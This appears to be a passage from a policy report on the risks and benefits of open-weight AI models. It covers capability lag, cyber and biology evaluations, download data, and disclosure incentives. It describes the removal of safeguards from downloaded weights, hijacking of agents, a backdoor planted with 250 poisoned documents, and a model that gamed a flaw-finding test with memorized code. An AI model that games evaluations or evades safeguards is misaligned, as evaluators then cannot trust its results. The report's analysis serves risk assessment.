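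He would instead restrict China's access to advanced chips and act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted laws against its unlawful use, so the two sides are fairly close on this point. Amodei also repeats his call for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

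The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" without saying whether a testing requirement would count as one. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with pre-release testing, because a test shows what a model could do before it has harmed anyone. Waiting for evidence of harm is risky with a closed model but sometimes workable, since the developer can still withdraw it. Developers can't withdraw open weights after releasing them, so the evidence would come too late for them to act on it.

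Even so, a single test for all models could, like a shutdown requirement, be much harder for open-weight models to meet. Suppose two models are equally able to help design a weapon, and both have safeguards against doing so. A regulator might pass the closed model because its safeguards work and fail the open-weight model because users can remove them. Above some level of capability, the test would then effectively ban open weights. Amodei doesn't want to assume that outcome, and he mentions research into training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If those methods don't work, his position would be much closer to a ban on the most capable open-weight models than his post suggests.

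American tests would not stop people from downloading dangerous foreign models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit from it too.

### Too few people in control, or too many

Closed models can also fail if an outsider breaks in, or if a fault goes unnoticed because nobody outside the company can inspect the model. The signatories warn that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

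Open weights don't automatically solve this problem, because thousands of companies building on the same open-weight model may all inherit the same flaw. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to make models' behaviour more varied, while Bostrom warns that sharing code and methods could make models more alike. The signatories' argument is therefore strongest if there are many independently trained models, which open weights alone don't guarantee.

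The political version of the argument concerns power. In an essay published on 10 August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described control by one government or company as AI's greatest danger, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He rejected the idea that a sufficiently enlightened absolute power would look after everyone, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Meta released a new open-weight model the same day. PPC Land points out that the essay never mentioned advertising, which brings in most of Meta's revenue.

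In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly argues that proprietary AI systems through which people will get their information are a greater near-term danger than misuse of open models. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will discuss, whereas users of an open-weight model can change its behaviour. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models also make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

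The strongest reply is that weights are only one source of power. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's view that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and that open models only partly help because people still need computers to train and run them. Bostrom argued nine years earlier that if everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to those with the most computing power and data. Open weights would then take some power from AI laboratories but leave a great deal with the owners of data centres, several of which signed the July letter.

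A company that publishes its weights today can keep its next model closed. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness isn't a credible promise to share advanced AI if the developer is free to reverse it. Copies already in circulation would remain, but would become less valuable as closed models improved.

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it could make the race between developers closer. He was writing mostly about publishing code and research ideas, but the reasoning partly applies to weights. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to make a very powerful system safe. With a year's lead it can do the work and stay ahead, but with a three-month lead it may skip the work to avoid being overtaken. A closer race also makes developers less willing to accept safeguards that slow a system down.

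He also gives the best replies to this objection. Information released long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may make little difference. If competitors believe they will share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to rush. Publishing the weights of a model behind the frontier also gives the leader's closest rivals little they don't already have. But Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind, so a developer that paused for long could still lose most of its lead over them.

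The number of people with access matters too, if attack is easier than defence. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a 1% chance of using it catastrophically in a given year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 5% for five holders and 63% for a hundred. Bostrom makes the same point without numbers, using the example of a cheap engineered organism that would be very expensive to defend against. He tentatively concludes that openness is mostly beneficial in the near term but probably worsens the long-term political risks. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna noted that the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and described many people's fear of concentrated power as justified.

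Zuckerberg's argument is strongest against the calculation's assumption that every catastrophe is equally bad. An engineered epidemic could be just as deadly whether five people or a hundred had the system needed to create it. But a government that used AI to control its population would be far harder to resist if nobody else had comparable AI. The case for restricting access is therefore much stronger for models that could help create a pandemic than for models whose main danger is the power they give their owners.

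## What tests of open-weight models show

In tests from 2026, the best open-weight models were usually four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The length of this lag affects the marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model, because closed developers control who can use a new ability until open-weight models catch up.

### Measuring the lag

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model of any kind, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. It measured the lag for each day by counting back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's highest-scoring open-weight model.

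For example, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The closed model GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November. If catching up means getting a higher score, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind when it came out. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

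Epoch's average lag of four months relies on an easier test than the one in the Kimi example. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. With the stricter test, the average lag would be six months.

The gap may be even longer than that. Epoch points out that closed developers don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on improving public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private benchmarks often use copies of open-weight models run by outside hosts. These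 copies may perform worse than the originals, which would exaggerate the gap.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured the lag on hacking alone. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks needed some technical background, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

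AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. The longer lag could also reflect a weaker ability to sustain a long plan rather than less knowledge of hacking.

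Other estimates fall in the same range. In July the American government's testing centre, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for particular skills.

| Estimate (2026) | What the tests measured | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter test |
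| CAISI, July | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's 2026 figure for hacking is smaller than the gap of 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four. Each new figure depends on a few releases, so one strong model can change it.

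AISI warns that its results can't support conclusions about other capabilities. That matters most for biology, where attackers may have the greatest advantage and none of these estimates measures the lag.

### How much time defenders get

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November. But AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

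*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But repairing a vulnerability can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Firefox's developers publish repairs to its code before users receive them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned these repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

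Lower costs could shorten the preparation time further. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

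In biology, the best evidence comes from a trial with people. AI models already outperform PhD-level experts on written biology questions and laboratory troubleshooting, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But someone can know the right procedure and still fail to carry it out in the lab. Benchmarks also don't show whether a beginner would ask the model the right questions or recognise a bad answer.

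*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use language models and the rest to use only the internet, and asked everyone to complete laboratory tasks that could be useful for both legitimate and harmful work. They registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and independent adjudicators judged the outcomes.

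Of the participants with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

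The main result rules out a dramatic effect, but a worrying one is still possible. Few participants in either group succeeded, so a rough calculation puts the true effect of AI on the completion rate anywhere from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would almost double the rate. The study would have needed many more participants or an easier final outcome to detect a change of that size reliably.

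The models also dated from mid-2025, and AI companies have released much better ones since. The trial is more informative about open-weight models, because they trail the frontier. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading closed models of that period, scores 147.3 on Epoch's index. The first open-weight model to pass it in Epoch's data was probably Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 in January 2026. If general scores are a fair guide to ability in biology, the trial gives some reassurance about open-weight models released before then, but much less about Kimi K2.6 and its successors. People may also have become better at using AI since the summer of 2025.

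### Testing before the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a developer that wants to know the risk of publishing the weights has to test what the model could do without those safeguards. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company made a version as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with the weights.

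This version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it wasn't a substantial advance over them. OpenAI cited both results in its decision to publish.

The comparison with other open-weight models estimates marginal risk, and the comparison with o3 tests the model against a fixed limit. However, OpenAI set that limit and ran the tests itself, and the worst case it found was only the worst its staff could produce in the time they had.

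Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Restoring the missing knowledge took more than ten times as much effort as defeating earlier safeguards added after training.

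The models had only 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models, so the results may not apply to those larger models. The models tested could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering would therefore hinder people who don't know where to look more than experts who already have the documents.

Filtering also seems less likely to work for hacking. A model can write useful code without knowing how to handle a dangerous virus, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai set out to build a better coding model and also got one that was very good at finding security flaws. This was partly deliberate, since the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*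 (2026).

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks for further safety work. On 29 September Anthropic published its tests of the model. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that its weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers. They acknowledged that defenders could benefit from these capabilities too.

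The main comparison used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be chance. With only 41 flaws, the 410 attempts must include many repeats, so a few easy flaws could account for much of both totals.

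On a second benchmark, which Anthropic developed, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on none. Human researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in other software.

Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but much lower at turning flaws into attacks, with 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe Z.ai's figures as not independently verified. The ExploitBench scores are much higher than Anthropic's because ExploitBench can also give credit for partial progress towards an attack.

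Some commentators thought the alarm over GLM-5.3 was exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint British and American test in July of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, according to CAISI, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. These results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, a different model that produced complete attacks in Anthropic's tests two months later.

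In a better check, the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that required several linked stages of attack, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

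Irregular also found a reason to doubt some measurements of hacking ability. It hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code memorized from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, which wouldn't work on unfamiliar code. Sometimes, though, the memorized code only confirmed what the model had already found.

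This problem doesn't clearly favour GLM-5.3 over its rivals, because Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Memory of the original code also can't easily explain the previously unknown flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with the model. But those researchers were experts, and an ordinary attacker might get less from it.

The other independent estimates disagree about how capable GLM-5.3 is. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Counting back from August, that would put it at the level of systems from roughly when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that a model with serious hacking abilities is now available to anyone. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 matches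 Mythos Preview depends more on which test is used.

Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, also reports the objections that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and that running GLM-5.3 takes a great deal of computing power. The independent tests largely answer the first objection. Many attackers could get around the second by renting access. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. But a company that rents out the model can watch for misuse, so attackers who want to avoid detection still need powerful hardware.

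### Real targets, defenders and repeated releases

A laboratory test can show that a model can carry out an attack, but not how often people will use it for one. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders responding to the intrusion, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results apply more to poorly protected organisations than to a well-guarded bank. Estimating the actual harm also requires records of how people use the models.

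These tests also leave out most of the benefit to defenders. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 during July's intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI had rated that model the most capable at hacking of the open-weight models it had tested. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Researchers could test this by giving the same model to attackers and defenders of a realistic network and measuring how much damage the attackers did with and without it.

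The tests are also poorly suited to detecting risk that builds up over several releases. On Epoch's index, the open-weight model Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July 2025, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 in January and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 in April. The largest step was 3.4 points, and a developer could have called any of them modest. The total rise was almost six points in nine months, compared with about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

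## How open-weight models are used, and what outside safety research gains

Open-weight models have cut costs for some companies, and they let outside researchers run experiments that closed models don't allow. The number of people who benefit from these models or misuse them is much harder to estimate, because downloaded models don't send back usage data. The available indirect evidence consists of download counts, traffic through hosting services, and companies' own reports of their savings.

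### Whose models people download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in the summer of 2025.

Alibaba accounts for the whole Chinese lead. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the Chinese total. The other Chinese developers together had roughly 208 million, far fewer than American developers. Meta's Llama models similarly made up about two-thirds of American downloads. At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* called adoption of newer Chinese entrants such as Z.ai and Moonshot "quite limited". Models from these companies later caused the most alarm in the United States.

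Estimates of China's share of open-weight model downloads vary because researchers count different models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models, gives much higher shares for popular new models, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives the corresponding American share.

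| Source | Downloads counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, reported by The Decoder | All models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

China comes first in every row, but its lead ranges from about one percentage point to 21.

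None of these figures counts users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees may count once, while an automated test that fetches a small model every night counts 365 times a year. Among downloads for which the model's size is known, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a report on Hugging Face's summer study. The most capable open-weight models have more than 100 billion weights, so total downloads show very little about how many people use those models.

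Companies' own totals need even more caution. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million in February 2026, a pace of less than a billion in six months. Downloads may have grown very quickly, or Alibaba may have counted more models. Alibaba also claimed over 300,000 derivatives, models made by adapting an existing one. Hugging Face counted 151,448, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research.

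Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, is a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter measures it in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Among the ten open models with the most traffic each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. DeepSeek had 31% and Xiaomi 27%, and Qwen didn't dominate on OpenRouter.

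By April, models from Chinese developers processed more than 45% of all weekly tokens on OpenRouter, including those for closed models, according to the Manhattan Institute. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare models and switch between them. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run models on their own machines.

### What buyers save

Chinese laboratories charge far less for their best products than foreign competitors do, as Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, found for a US congressional commission. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* cites a second-hand estimate from the bank UBS that their prices are typically 10% to 20% of foreign ones. Figures from Mozilla give a similar ratio for open models in general. These models handle 20% of tokens but earn only 4% of revenue, according to Open Source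 Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Revenue per token is therefore about a sixth of what closed models earn:

(4 ÷ 20) ÷ (96 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.17

Part of that difference reflects quality, since customers pay more for a better model. But any company with enough computers can also host an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, so the Manhattan Institute expects competition between hosts to push the price of open-weight models towards the cost of computing.

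Revolut, a British digital bank, says it cut its AI coding costs by about 90%, to an average of $0.30 per million tokens. David Abitbol, who runs the bank's AI infrastructure, gave the figures in a talk at the AI Engineer conference in New York. According to Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese*, about 2,000 engineers now use Z.ai's open-weight model GLM by default and turn to Claude or OpenAI's Codex for harder work.

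A 90% fall in the price of a token cuts the bill by less than 90% if use grows. Revolut had limited its engineers' spending on Claude, and removed the limits after switching because it wanted them to use AI more. If they used three times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, spending would fall by 70%. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* describes the 90% as a fall in spending, which would mean that use had hardly grown.

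The figure may also omit cloud services, specialist staff and monitoring. Abitbol didn't say whether the bank owned or rented the 56 Nvidia chips that run the model, according to Digitalic. He reported that engineers spent 60% less time writing code, but Revolut didn't separate the effect of the new model from that of removing the limits. The saving is probably real, but outsiders can't calculate its size from these numbers.

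Smaller firms would find it hard to copy Revolut. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the Belgian research centre imec tested several models on 64 real coding tasks. The leading closed model solved 40. The largest open-weight model matched it but needed a machine with eight of the chips Revolut uses. A model small enough for one chip solved about a third of the tasks. Revolut has about 36 engineers for each chip, but a firm with 20 engineers would need eight chips to run the largest model, which is 14 times as much hardware per engineer. It could instead pay a host by the token, but it would then have to send its code to the host's machines.

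The other reported savings also come from large companies. Uber halved its AI costs after using up a year's budget in three months, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Companies trying to cut such bills also set spending limits and sent simple requests to cheaper models, so open weights may explain only part of the saving. The German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models in the coming year, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

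There is better evidence that the benefits reach many developers. Hugging Face found that models published by independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers adapt large companies' models or compress them to run on cheaper hardware. 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese models.

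A few laboratories therefore supply most of the starting models, but many other people build on them. Open models account for a small share of revenue, so the laboratories seem to gain more influence than income from them. Luong argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. Customers could still come to depend on Alibaba for better models, and Alibaba could stop publishing them.

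### Experiments that need the weights

Users of a closed model see only its inputs and outputs. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations in between. With the weights, a researcher can record those calculations, change some of them and see whether the model behaves differently. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

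Open weights also let researchers test a model apart from the service that hosts it. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The Manhattan Institute reports that this happened even with weights downloaded from Hugging Face, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't explain it. Outsiders who could reach the model only through that service would have had trouble ruling out filters as the cause.

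CAISI's tests also provide evidence that openness does not cause every weakness found in open-weight models. Software agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two leading American closed models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

Other findings depended less on open weights. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, which matters to any hospital or bank that adapts a model. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of tampering used closed developers' fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model on their own data without receiving its weights.

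Researchers who study the filtering of training data need to control the training, which published weights don't let them do. Filtering worked well for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, but a different filter had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from such studies that removing a whole scientific field may produce lasting protection, while removing examples of a general tendency, such as toxic language, doesn't. Published weights also don't show how much data the developer filtered. Casper and colleagues say developers often don't report this, which makes the results hard to compare.

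Closed developers also contribute to this kind of research. Anthropic and AISI showed that as few as 250 documents planted in the training data can give a language model a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

These examples show that some safety research requires open weights, but not how much. Counting every published study that used open-weight models would exaggerate the benefit, because researchers also choose these models for their low cost and convenience. A useful count would include only experiments that researchers couldn't have done with another kind of access.

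Many of those experiments also don't need the newest model. A closed developer could publish an older one for researchers and keep its best model private. The Manhattan Institute says leading laboratories don't do this, partly because they fear distillation. Results from older models might not apply to newer ones, but outsiders could at least use the older models to develop their methods.

### Access without a download

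A closed developer can give researchers more than its ordinary service without publishing the weights.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | Send requests and study the answers | Safeguards may block the test |
| Fine-tuning service | Study how new training changes behaviour | The developer can reject the training data |
| Special access for chosen evaluators | Test with fewer safeguards, or before release | The developer decides who takes part |
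| Open weights | Study and change the model's internal calculations | The training data may remain secret |
| Open-source release | Also study how training shaped the model | Repeating the training may cost too much |

Special access can be better than open weights for finding a danger before release, when the developer can still act on it. But it is worse for checking a developer that doesn't want criticism, unless someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators, as Anthropic's framework would allow.

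Safety researchers need to try to defeat a company's safeguards, but its terms of service may forbid this. Researchers who break those terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. Legal protection would help them. A safe harbour is a company commitment or a law that protects people from punishment for testing in good faith, usually if they avoid harming others and report what they find.

That promise doesn't stop a closed model from refusing a request, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. Researchers would also need an exemption from some safeguards, and the developer would need a way to check who they were. Even with both, they couldn't examine the model's internal calculations unless the developer gave them further access.

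### Public money for research, or rules

Opponents of binding rules can argue that governments should pay for safety research instead. A law can only require precautions that someone knows how to take, and Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. No known method makes safeguards permanent, so a law requiring permanent safeguards would amount to a ban on open weights. Better methods might let developers publish models that are safer and still useful.

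The mixed results on filtering support this argument. If lawmakers had required filtering after it worked in small models, developers might have had to pay for a method that did little for larger ones. Public money could also help researchers who can't afford to train or run large models. Hugging Face reports growing discussion of public funding for suitable data centres, particularly in Europe and Britain.

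Supporters of rules can accept all this and still argue that research isn't enough. Safety research is largely a public good, because other companies can use a published method without paying for it. A company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit, so it tends to spend too little. Casper and colleagues say there is little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. Underfunding could explain that, although research in a new field would be scarce anyway.

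Public funding solves the problem of paying for the research, but companies may still not use the results. Suppose a government spends $30 million developing a safeguard that ten companies could use. For each company, using it would cost $8 million, bring the company $5 million in benefits and prevent $20 million of harm to other people. If all ten used it, the public and the companies together would gain:

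10 × ($5m + $20m − $8m) − $30m = $140m

But each company would lose $3 million by using the safeguard, so none would adopt it voluntarily and the government would have wasted its $30 million. Requiring companies to use it, or subsidizing each one by more than $3 million, would solve the problem. If using the safeguard cost only $2 million, companies would adopt it without either.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much safeguards burden the companies that use them. The *Deep Ignorance* filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents, and a company might worry that this would make its model less useful. Research alone could be enough to get companies to adopt safeguards that also please customers, but it is less likely to be enough when the safeguards mainly protect other people.

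Rules can also increase spending on research. If a company couldn't release a model until it passed a safety test, it would have a reason to pay for methods that help models pass. The Manhattan Institute proposes a voluntary arrangement. Laboratories would get an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate on security, and in return would regularly publish the weights of capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This would tie the release of weights to safety research, but only for laboratories that chose to take part.

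### The bias in records of misuse

A company that runs a closed model can publish the misuse it finds in its records. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for copies on other people's machines, so it can't trace a case of misuse back to its source, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out. The number of known cases therefore depends on how visible misuse is as well as how common it is:

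Known cases = actual cases × chance that a case becomes known

An invented example shows how misleading this can be.

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases of misuse | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a case becomes known | 10% | 1% |
| Known cases | 100 | 20 |

In this example, people misuse the open-weight models twice as often as the closed models, but the closed models have five times as many known cases. Banning users can make this bias worse, because someone banned from a closed service may download an open-weight model and continue. The public record would then contain only the misuse that the closed service's company saw.

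Companies with closed models also have incomplete records. A company may miss misuse or decide not to publish an embarrassing case, and it often can't see what happens after a user copies an answer into another program. Some open-weight use is visible to the companies that host the models. Because the records are incomplete for both kinds of model, a small number of known cases of open-weight misuse isn't evidence that these models are safe or that many more cases are hidden.

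The bias is smaller for harms that leave public evidence. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find such images without access to anyone's computer, although they may struggle to identify the model that made a particular image. Private advice on writing malicious software leaves much less evidence. Thousands of language models online have had their safeguards deliberately disabled, but that number doesn't show how many people use them, or for what.

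A fair comparison would also need to account for the total amount of use. A hundred cases among a million users would be more worrying than a hundred among a billion, and download counts don't show how many people use a model. Researchers could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of victims and trying to identify the model used in each case. That would avoid relying on developers' records, but it would work only where the victims knew someone had harmed them and the attack left enough evidence to identify a model.

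Developers could also learn how people use a model before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish. This would produce a record of misuse for a model that later became open-weight. But people planning serious harm would have good reason to wait until they could download the weights.

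## Whether voluntary disclosure works

AI companies publish a lot about their models without any law requiring it, but they often leave out what outsiders would need to judge how safe the models are. Most score badly on the main transparency index. Companies have also tended to weaken their safety commitments when revising them, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. This record counts against the theory that disclosure can replace mandates, which predicts that even companies with something to hide will end up revealing it.

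### Why silence should give a company away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the argument separately in 1981. It is known as the unravelling result because each company that discloses makes it harder for the others to stay silent.

Suppose four developers sell similar models, and each knows how safe its own model is. On a scale from 0 to 100, A's model scores 90, B's 80, C's 40 and D's 30. Customers know these four scores but not which developer has which. They pay for the safety they expect, so a developer earns $1 million for every point customers expect its model to score. If nobody publishes a score, customers expect the average, 60, from everyone. A can earn $90 million instead of $60 million by proving its score, so it does. Customers then expect 50 from each of the other three, the average of their scores, which gives B a reason to publish too.

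| Developers still silent | Score customers expect from them | Next to publish | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 60 | A (90) | $30 million |
| B, C, D | 50 | B (80) | $30 million |
| C, D | 35 | C (40) | $5 million |
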